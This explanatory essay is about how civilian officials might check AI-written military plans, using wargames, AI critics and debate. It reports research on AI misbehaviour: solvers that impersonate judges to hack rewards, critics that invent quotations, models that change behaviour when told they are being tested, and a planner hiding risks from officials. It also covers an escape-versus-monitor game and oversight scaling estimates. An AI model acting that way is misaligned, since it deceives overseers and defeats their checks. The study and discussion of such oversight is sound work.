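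Language models have already played convincing opponents. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored off Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage of the boarding. These moves split the human players. Some wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

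Experts on Russia thought the AI was too rational. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that it never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, although real Russian leaders take more risks and make more symbolic gestures. The AI's instructions penalized escalation, which encouraged caution. Its reasons were also unclear, because the designers had asked it for a short rationale but not for the alternatives it rejected.

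Kenneth Payne of King's College London got almost the opposite result in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

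In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model deliberately chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more extreme one.

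GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its matches. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. A ministry replaying the island plan would still have reason to worry, because an AI playing the neighbor may behave quite differently if it is told that it must act before the brigade lands on Friday.

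League and Dawson expected the same nuclear use when they ran their own wargame of a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, but at first they didn't find it. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red got additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle a long-standing border dispute on its own terms, and the two sides fought a nuclear war.

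| Game | What the AI was told to pursue | How it chose moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe | Weighted Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | Wrote its own | Pressure short of open war, no direct nuclear threat |
| Payne | National interests in a set crisis, often with a deadline | Picked from a menu of 30 | Tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Goals it set for itself | Wrote its own | No war |
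| League and Dawson, third version | Victory in the border dispute | Wrote its own | Nuclear use |

League and Dawson suspect that the goals a designer sets cause more of the escalation than the models do. Others have blamed the models' training text, which contains a lot about coercion and nuclear strategy and less about backing down. The evidence doesn't yet show which explanation is right, because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the freedom to write moves. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model, changing only these two things.

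Whatever the cause, whoever writes the AI enemy's instructions can make it timid or reckless. A planner who wanted the island plan to pass could add a penalty for escalation and get a neighbor that never attacks. The official should therefore read those instructions, which are in ordinary language, and have the game replayed with several different goals for Red.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that one sentence telling models they were taking an alignment test changed their judgments about war. Systems from 13 groups of developers showed the effect, giving less weight to military and economic costs. An AI that can tell it is in a ministry's test might therefore play the neighbor differently than it would in a more realistic setting.

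Playing more games with the same model doesn't reveal its biases. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak 100 times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the simulated world. A thousand such games would have made the invasion look certain. To find them, a ministry has to compare the model with other sources, such as other developers' models, human players or historical cases.

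Earlier studies pointed the same way as Payne's. In a 2024 policy brief, Stanford HAI reported that all five language models in a simulated crisis showed some form of escalation. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in another game that year. According to Payne's summary, they found the models significantly more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models are now several generations old.

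### Whether such games should inform a plan

Some wargamers think that using AI players defeats the purpose of a wargame. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie call it a category error to treat games played entirely by language models as wargaming, which they regard as a way to study how people think. They argue that researchers can learn about the models from such games, but little about a war that people would run. Cohen similarly objects that an AI has no personal grudges and doesn't forget things as people do, while grudges and forgetting both affect what leaders do in a crisis.

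League and Dawson reply that future leaders will probably make decisions with AI advisers, so a game without AI would also be unrealistic. The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of the game. The objection is strong if the official wants to know how likely the neighbor is to attack, because nobody has shown that an AI player's choices match those of the neighbor's leaders. It matters less when the official is checking the plan for weaknesses, since a sunken freighter would block the channel whether a person or a program thought of it. Intelligence analysts can judge separately whether the neighbor would try it.

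Matlin and Riedl (2026) take a stricter view in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*. They argue that wargames that rely on language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response unless they have an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if outsiders can inspect it. Until a wargame has one, they would use open-ended wargames to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions. They also say ordinary benchmarks can't establish that a system is safe for this work.

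Matlin and Riedl worry mainly that language models may fill every role. One model plays the neighbor and describes what the neighbor attempts, and another acts as umpire and describes what happens, so whatever the models write counts as fact in the game. Matlin and Riedl list five ways this can go wrong. One is escalation caused by the umpire's rulings. Another is what they call decision laundering. In the island case, a minister who had already decided to send the brigade could present the choice as the result of 10,000 games.

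Their rule is right for any claim that a plan survived. A ministry that approves the landing because it won 95 percent of its AI-played games is relying entirely on the players and the umpire. But the rule seems too strict for flaws that people can confirm without the game. If the harbor authority says that a wreck would close the channel for a month, the official no longer needs to trust the model that suggested the problem. An AI could still steer the decision away from some options by reporting only their flaws, even if every flaw was real, so the ministry should run the same number of games against every option.

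### AI umpires

An AI umpire can rule on thousands of moves and give a reason for each, but it may rule differently on the same move. Epstein tested this with 378 moves from nine games of a computer-run exercise about an AI security incident. A player stated the odds that a move would work, the umpire turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls the same and changed only the umpire, so any change in an outcome came from the ruling.

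In a test with Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as umpires, the amount of freedom the umpire had affected how repeatable the outcomes were more than the choice of AI did. When the umpire started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, a second run changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes, compared with 14 to 16 percent when it set the number on its own. Replacing one AI with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than running the same one again.

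A few changed rulings can decide a game. Suppose the landing depends on ten rulings, and each has an independent 15 percent chance of coming out differently on a second run. The chance that at least one differs is then 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent.

Totals can hide disagreements over individual rulings. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook gave, but the number of successful moves changed by only 8 because most of the reversals canceled out. One published finding of the exercise depended on just 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often that finding appeared. An official can ask how many rulings each conclusion from a game depends on and have a second umpire make those rulings again.

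Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, so a rulebook with a wrong number would score perfectly. The moves also came from a fixed script, whereas a real Red player would have responded to each ruling. In a live game, changing one early ruling could lead to a very different war.

### Whether a weaker opponent can expose a stronger planner

A superhuman planner raises a problem for wargames, because no human Red team could plan as well. The board game Go offers some evidence that an opponent can find a planner's weaknesses without matching its ability. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. By the early 2020s, the program KataGo played far better than any person.

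In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. The attacking program played against fixed copies of KataGo, moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It could compute how the copy it was playing would respond in any position, but it learned only from its own moves. Its training took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength.

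The attacker was so weak at Go that human amateurs beat it easily. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo didn't notice until too late. Human experts learned the same trick and used it to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs without a computer's help. Amateurs, the attacker and KataGo can't be ranked in a single order of skill, because the amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs.

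The weakness was hard to repair. The first attack that Wang and colleagues found made KataGo pass its turn too early. After they blocked that attack, they trained a new attacker, which found the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defenses: training KataGo on prepared examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

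A ministry doesn't need a Red team that could write a better plan than the AI planner, and it shouldn't dismiss a critic for planning badly. Once the planner has corrected the faults found in one wargame, it needs to face a new Red team, because beating the old one again proves little.

The attacker had much better conditions than a ministry would, however. It had a fixed copy of its opponent to practice on and could play an enormous number of games, and the winner was always clear. Training in Go also uses the rules of the real game, so a weakness found in practice is real. A ministry can provide a fixed copy too, but it can run that many games only by computer, and the winner then depends on a combat model that may be wrong.

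An enemy could use the same method. If the neighbor obtained a copy of the planner, it could train an attacker against that copy before the war. This would be easier if the planner were built on a commercial model, since the neighbor might be able to buy access to the same model.

### A plan tuned to the simulator

A planner can also learn the weaknesses of the reviewers' wargame. Suppose the ministry's simulator has a crude rule that submarines never attack within 20 miles of a coast. Nobody noticed the rule, because it rarely affected plans written by people. An AI planner that tries thousands of routes will find that ships following the shoreline always arrive. It recommends that route and reports, truthfully, that the plan won every game. In a real war, submarines would attack those ships near the shore.

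Even an honest planner can do this by keeping the versions that score well. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), which presents a test for AI-written courses of action, warns that its scoring, including a wargame check, may reward features that would not survive expert review. The test has 50 simple cases built from templates, so a planner would not have to search far to find what scores well.

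Luck can also inflate a score, but this is easier to correct. Suppose a planner writes 100 versions of a plan, each with an 80 percent chance of winning in the simulator, and plays each version 50 times. By chance alone, the best version will win about 46 of its 50 games, or 92 percent. If the ministry plays that version again in new games, its score will fall back to about 80 percent. New games won't expose the submarine rule, though, because it applies in every game.

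To find errors like that, the ministry has to test the plan on a simulator that the planner has never used. Suppose the coastal route wins 97 percent of games on the first simulator and 60 percent on the second, while a simpler route wins 88 and 85 percent. The simpler route is the safer choice, although it looked worse in the original test. The official can compare these four numbers without knowing anything about submarines, then ask the modelers why the coastal route's results differ so much between the simulators.

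A large difference between the two simulators is a reason to investigate before rejecting the plan, because the second simulator may be the one that is wrong. Agreement between them is reassuring only if different people built them from different data. Davis and Blumenthal's complaint about reused assumptions applies here, because two simulators that took the submarine rule from the same older model would both show the coast as safe.

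The ministry also has to keep the planner from gradually fitting its plans to the second simulator, which will happen if the ministry sends back the results each time and asks for a better plan. Reviewers should use the simulator once, near the end, and return only the decision and the reasons that people have confirmed. A game with human players and umpires can serve as another independent test, since it doesn't share the software's rules. A naval officer playing the neighbor would probably send the submarines to the coast on the first turn.

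## Using other AI systems to find flaws

A human Red player can catch an error that two simulators share, but ministries have few such players, and a game takes days. Other AI systems can read a plan in minutes and report what seems wrong with it. This helps a civilian official only if the official can tell the sound objections from the mistaken or dishonest ones.

### One system objects and a person confirms

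In the simplest arrangement, which researchers call critique, one AI system reads the plan and lists possible flaws, and a person checks which of them are real. Two phone calls could confirm the shallow channel into the second port, for example. To make other objections as easy to check, the staff can require the critic to quote the passage it objects to, describe how the operation would fail, and name someone outside the planning staff who would know whether the objection is right. An official can then reject any objection that quotes words the plan doesn't contain.

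Critiques written by AI models have helped people find flaws in texts shorter than military plans. William Saunders and colleagues showed this for summaries in 2022, and Nat McAleese and colleagues showed it for computer code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critics in this early work could also invent problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticize, so a ministry that buys a better planner may also need a better critic.

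False alarms take up the official's time. Suppose the critic lists 40 possible flaws in the island plan, 10 of them are real, and each takes half an hour to check. The official needs 20 hours to check them all and spends 15 of those hours on false alarms. Checking only the 10 that the critic ranks as most damaging would take five hours, but the official would then be relying on the critic's ranking.

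### Two systems argue and a person decides

In debate, two AI systems take opposite sides and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems by rewarding the winner. They hoped lying would become a losing strategy, because the opponent gains by exposing the lie.

Suppose the planner claims in the island plan that the brigade can unload at the second port within 48 hours. It argues that each of the 300 vehicles takes 10 minutes and that the port has two cranes, so unloading takes 25 hours. The critic answers that one crane has been broken since the spring, which doubles the time to 50 hours. The planner replies that four of the six ships have ramps, so 200 vehicles can drive off and the working crane has to lift only 100, which takes about 17 hours. The critic accepts the arithmetic but objects that the pier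 is too high for those ramps at low tide.

The official started with a question about unloading a whole brigade, and the only question left is the height of a pier, which the harbor authority can answer. But neither system mentioned the island's wells, so an official who judges only the points in dispute won't learn about them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that debate lets a judge with limited time get right answers to problems far harder than those in NP, provided that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one may find an argument whose flaw nobody can locate in time.

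The first experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind and colleagues found smaller gains or none when nothing was hidden from the judge. An official with a 400-page plan is between these two cases, because nothing is hidden but the official has read little of it. A debater who points to the right page is therefore still useful.

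### Laypeople as judges

The best recent evidence on laypeople comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They asked 507 people, recruited online, about little-known technologies such as supersonic airliners. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one. In the debate condition, the person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In another condition, a single copy argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one, and answered the person's questions.

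Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Debate may have helped less than the 16-point gain suggests, because people who guessed again would have moved from 41.3 to about 50 percent, only about 8 points below the result with debate.

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Among people who began with little confidence, 76.7 percent of judgments were correct after a debate, compared with 56.4 percent after a single adviser. Of the answers this group had right at first, 11.8 percent were wrong after a debate, compared with 40.7 percent after a single adviser. An official who hears only the planner's own briefing is in the same position as the people with one adviser.

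Accuracy also rose, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, when Carro and colleagues had small groups of judges vote and gave more weight to confident members. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judgments were that confident. A ministry could therefore have five officials read a debate separately and write down their verdicts and confidence before they meet.

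The questions in these experiments all had known factual answers. Nobody had to judge whether a brigade would deter a government, and a debate on that might reward the system that gives the more convincing account.

### AI systems as judges

A ministry may also want an AI judge, perhaps to screen 100 plans before officials read the best five. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent and made no clear difference to the accuracy of several other leading models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, although chance could explain this. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

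Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They had a stronger model solve programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with each solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with one in which the judge received only the solver's defense of its own work. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

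The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In one of the failed pairings, transcript reviewers found that the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. With a critic, the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of testing them. A tired official could easily do the same, writing "the critic raised concerns about the port" without calling the port to check.

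The first critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal rarely changed a verdict. This helps a busy staff, because one independent critique takes less time than a full debate. The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

### Critics that learn to win

Developers can also use debate to train a planner. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, where the judge's verdicts could be compared with the right answers. A weaker AI judge supplied the solver's rewards. When the solver trained alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

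Adding a critic that received whatever reward the solver lost, a setup called debate, prevented most of this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic, and stayed near that peak. Training with the answer key reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without the critic and training with the answer key.

But the setup also gave the critic an incentive to mislead. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

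That last result qualifies the finding that one critique is enough. A civilian official is closer to the weakened judge than to one that can work out the answer, so the planner should get a chance to reply, at least to any objection that would be enough to reject the plan. Short word limits and exact quotations would also make bluffing harder, but the limits would exclude some objections that need a longer explanation.

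### Advisers who may be lying

In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried a harsher test called Deception Chess. A weak player faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players. One adviser wanted the weak player to win, while the other two secretly wanted a loss. All three could argue about every move.

The player won the first game, but afterwards he put a 70 percent probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. The liars had suggested mostly good moves in the first half to earn his trust, and one of them talked him out of a mistake that the honest adviser had recommended. Later the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice that he believed would win, but the player refused because it looked so suspicious.

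The player in the second game was new to chess, and his advisers were much stronger. With time running out, he captured a rook on the advice of a lying adviser, while the honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder. He lost his queen as a result, and then the game. The organizer noted that the advisers could discuss little beyond the next move or two with a beginner. They relied on general principles instead, and the honest adviser struggled to show why his principles were the right ones to apply.

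Two games are very weak evidence, and the beginner's trouble with chess notation also hurt him. Still, an official with a deadline and no military training has much in common with him. The official is worse off in one respect, because a chess player soon sees how earlier advice turned out, while the official has to approve a war plan before any of it happens.

### How large a gap checking can bridge

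Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much stronger than its checker an AI system can be before checking fails. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the checker has rating C and the system trying to get past it has rating E, the checker's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − C)/400)).

With equal ratings, P is 1/2. If the checker is 400 points behind, P is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent.

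Each model got a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and two more ratings for each of four games, one as checker and one as evader. In Wargames, the fictional company OpenMind is close to building an AI system as capable as people in general. One model plays that system and tries to gain trust and escape, while another plays the company's monitor and tries to stop it. In each turn, which represents a month, both players send five actions to a narrator, played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which turns them into a story and tells each player what it would know. After five turns, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped.

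Every pair of models played 50 games, and the results determine the ratings. An opponent that a monitor stopped in 25 of the 50 games would have the same rating as the monitor, and one it stopped in only 5 would be rated about 382 points higher (400 × log₁₀(45/5)).

Engels and colleagues then considered checking in stages, where a trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Suppose the planner is 400 points above the first checker in general ability but only as good at evading as that checker is at catching, and that both skills rise one point for each point of general ability. A direct check succeeds half the time. With a model halfway between them, each checker is 200 points better at catching than the model it checks is at evading. Each stage then succeeds with probability 0.76, and both succeed with probability 0.76², or about 0.58.

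If the planner is also 400 points better at evading than the checker is at catching, a direct check succeeds 9 percent of the time. Adding the halfway model creates two stages that each succeed 24 percent of the time, so both succeed only about 6 percent of the time. Stages help in this example only when catching is easier than evading for models of equal general ability, which is a version of the claim that checking is easier than making.

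The table gives the estimates for a planner 400 points above the first checker, with the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | The checker's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program altered to misbehave on one input | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

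Debate's figure of 51.7 percent is barely better than chance, and it looks best mainly because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The Wargames figure is an estimate of how often one chatbot would contain another in a story about an AI company. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with military plans, so it doesn't show how likely a reviewer is to catch a flaw in one.

All the figures come from models available in early 2025, which are now several generations old. Their general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Newer models may be better at hiding flaws, finding them, or both.

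### When the checker makes the planner's mistakes

A critic can be honest and capable and still miss what the planner missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern holds for planning, the strongest critic available may also be the most likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

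In the same research, a model grading a better model marked wrong answers as right when it made the same error, and marked correct answers as wrong when it didn't know them. An AI checker might similarly reject the parts of a superhuman plan that make it better than a human's.

Polling more models doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions. An official who only counts votes would miss correct answers that were outvoted, so it makes more sense to read and check the dissenting models' reasons.

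Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasts, which matter for questions such as whether the neighbor will attack. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size and every pair has correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of

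n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models with r at 0.77 are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Three people with r at 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Even 100 such models would be worth only 1.3. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and these models are old. But three AI forecasts that agree on a 10 percent chance of attack are much closer to one opinion than to three.

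An AI checker can also accept outdated facts, even when it can give the current ones. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught small open models invented facts and then trained them on changed versions. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they often said yes to both the old and the new. If silt had reduced a channel's depth from 12 meters to 9, a checker might still confirm the old depth in a plan. The official should ask the checker "How deep is the channel?" instead of "Is the channel 12 meters deep?"

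### What independence would require

Buying the critic from another developer may do little to stop it from sharing the planning model's errors. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. The difference was about 7 points on a second leaderboard, which covered open models.

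Giving the critic different evidence from the planner's should help more. If the planner learned a port's capacity from an old handbook, a critic with the ministry's own port surveys can find errors in the handbook. Some checkers should also be people, because their mistakes are more likely to differ from those of an AI system.

The critic must also gain nothing from the plan's approval. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Training both systems on officials' approval could produce a milder form of this cooperation. Rewarding the critic for flaws that a person has confirmed, in proportion to the damage each would do, gives it a reason to object and less reason to bluff or quibble.

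Lone dissenters on panels of AI judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer, and less likely to abandon a right one, when the panel mixed different models. In panels of three copies of the same model, Carro and colleagues found that a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8 percent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 18.7 and 25.8 percent, so discussion favored the right answer. The difference was clearer in panels of seven.

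If two critics are independent, the official can also estimate how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one critic finds 12 flaws that people confirm, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second critic found half of the first one's flaws, so its 10 flaws are probably about half of the total, which would be about 20. The two lists contain 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain.

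Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. If the plan has 10 more flaws that neither critic can detect, the overlap between the lists doesn't change, so the estimate stays at 20 when the true number is 30. A staff can look for these blind spots by having engineers and officers plant known flaws in old plans. If both critics miss the same seven of 20 planted flaws, the ministry knows which kinds of flaw people should check for.

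### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketched a safety case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument that debate has made the system safe has four steps. First, training has made the system good at debate. Second, a system that is good at debate is honest in all but a small fraction of its answers. Third, continued training keeps that fraction small while the system is in use. Fourth, the setting can tolerate that many errors.

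Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make this argument convincingly. It also depends on conditions that a war plan would barely meet or fail to meet.

| Condition | What it means | For the island plan |
|---|---|---|
| No holding back | The system doesn't avoid good arguments in training to keep developers from reinforcing them | Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, for planners or any other system |
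| No unanswerable false arguments | A debater can't win with a flaw too hard for anyone to find | A long plan gives such flaws more places to hide |
| Good human input | People judge the final, small questions reliably enough | Plausible for the height of a pier, doubtful for the neighbor's reaction |
| Low stakes | A few bad answers can't do much damage | Not met: one bad landing could cost thousands of lives |

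The stakes are the biggest obstacle. Suppose training keeps the share of dishonest answers below 1 percent. A ministry that asks 1,000 questions about exercise timetables would get fewer than 10 dishonest answers and could tolerate them. But a planner that answered 999 questions honestly and lied about the landing would also satisfy the guarantee. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgments, so their argument wouldn't cover whether the island is worth a war.

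### Reading the planner's reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might look there for signs of a slanted estimate. When Kenton and colleagues told a solver to give wrong answers, it sometimes wrote early in training that it was supposed to do so. Some researchers who study models' inner workings find this kind of monitoring surprisingly helpful but fragile, because changes in training could accidentally make the written reasoning a worse guide to what a system is doing. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

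Developers can also look at a model's internal activity. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will need new methods of this kind to show that a system isn't holding back in training, so a ministry can't yet rely on such methods. If a planner's reasoning includes a line such as "the minister will reject 5,000 casualties, so use 50", the official should stop the review and investigate. Even if the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the official still needs to check the casualty estimate against outside evidence.

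## Dependencies that reviewers miss

Outside evidence can confirm every figure in a plan without revealing what the plan depends on. Suppose a plan needs at least one of an island's two ports to be open, and harbor logs support the planner's claim that each is open 90 percent of the time. Both ports rely on the same power station to run their cranes and harbor lights, and they close only when it is down, which is 10 percent of the time. The figure for each port is correct, but the ports always close together. The plan therefore has a 10 percent chance of failure, ten times the 1 percent the planner calculated by treating the closures as independent.

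Ten percent is the highest risk the stated figures allow, because the ports can't both be closed more often than either one is. A weaker dependence between them also raises the risk. If the station were down 5 percent of the time, and each port also closed independently often enough to bring its total to 10 percent, the plan would fail about 5.3 percent of the time.

Testing pairs of assumptions would show that the landing fails when both ports close, but the planner could reply that this happens only one time in 100. Random trials that closed each port independently would give about the same figure.

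### Who knows about the power station

How an official could find out about the station depends on who already knows.

| Kind of hidden dependency | How it could arise here | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the planner but not told | The planner's database lists the station as the supplier of both ports, but the plan's format has no place for electricity | A direct question |
| Unknown to everyone | Each harbor master knows only the local substation, and nobody has traced both lines back | Records, inspections and rehearsals |
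| Deliberately concealed | The planner expects the official to reject a 10 percent risk, so it describes each port separately | A source the planner doesn't control |

An official who suspects a link can look for it by comparing the two ports' closure logs, without knowing anything about electricity. In 100 days, each port should be closed on about 10. If the closures are independent, the logs should share about one closed day, but if one station causes them all, they will share all 10. This comparison can reveal only links that have already caused closures, so the official would miss a station that had never failed but that an enemy could destroy.

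### Liège, 1914

Before the First World War, Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and its General Staff planned to defeat France first by marching through neutral Belgium. Alfred von Schlieffen, an earlier chief of staff, had intended to cross the Netherlands as well. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) explains that Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, decided to leave the Dutch alone so that a blockaded Germany could still trade through their country. This left the armies a narrower corridor containing the Belgian fortress of Liège, which they now had to seize at the very start of the war.

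Histories generally report that Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the head of the civilian government, learned of the plan to attack Liège only around July 31, 1914. German troops entered Belgium on August 4. According to *August 3, 1914*, an account of the campaign's opening, only the General Staff knew of the plan, and its officers were especially careful to keep it from the Kaiser, who gossiped. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* describes a system in which many officers reported separately to the Kaiser, which let them keep secrets from even the most important decision-makers.

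A chancellor who knew only that the army would march through Belgium could believe he would have time to negotiate after mobilization. The need to take Liège removed most of that time. He also had no other plan to choose, because Moltke had dropped the alternative in 1913, which was to deploy against Russia first.

Secrecy explains only part of this failure. Stein points out that Germany's political leaders had explicitly approved the General Staff's operational planning and chose to defer to it, so Bethmann Hollweg might not have objected even if he had known earlier. But even without military training, he could have asked what the army had to do in the first week after mobilization and when it would become too late to stop.

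### The hostage rescue, 1980

In April 1980, the United States tried to rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran. Eight helicopters set out for Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert, and the mission needed at least six to continue. Only five were usable at the site, so the commanders called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft, and eight servicemen died.

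Six senior officers led by Admiral James Holloway then reviewed the operation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) lists the independent review of plans among the 11 major issues the group identified. Holloway's group also found that planners, to protect secrecy, had left out many useful measures, most of which a more precise security plan could have allowed. The force never held a full dress rehearsal, which would probably have exposed weaknesses in command.

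Secrecy affected the planning from the beginning. It prevented the general in charge from using an existing staff, so he had to assemble one from scattered units, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One*. The published edition of *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Turner* quotes a paper on intelligence support, which found that intelligence officers had to "deduce for themselves" what the planners intended. Nine days before the mission, the task force commander began a two-day meeting to review the plan with his own commanders, according to the State Department's *After Action Report*. But people who have worked on a plan for months are likely to share its assumptions.

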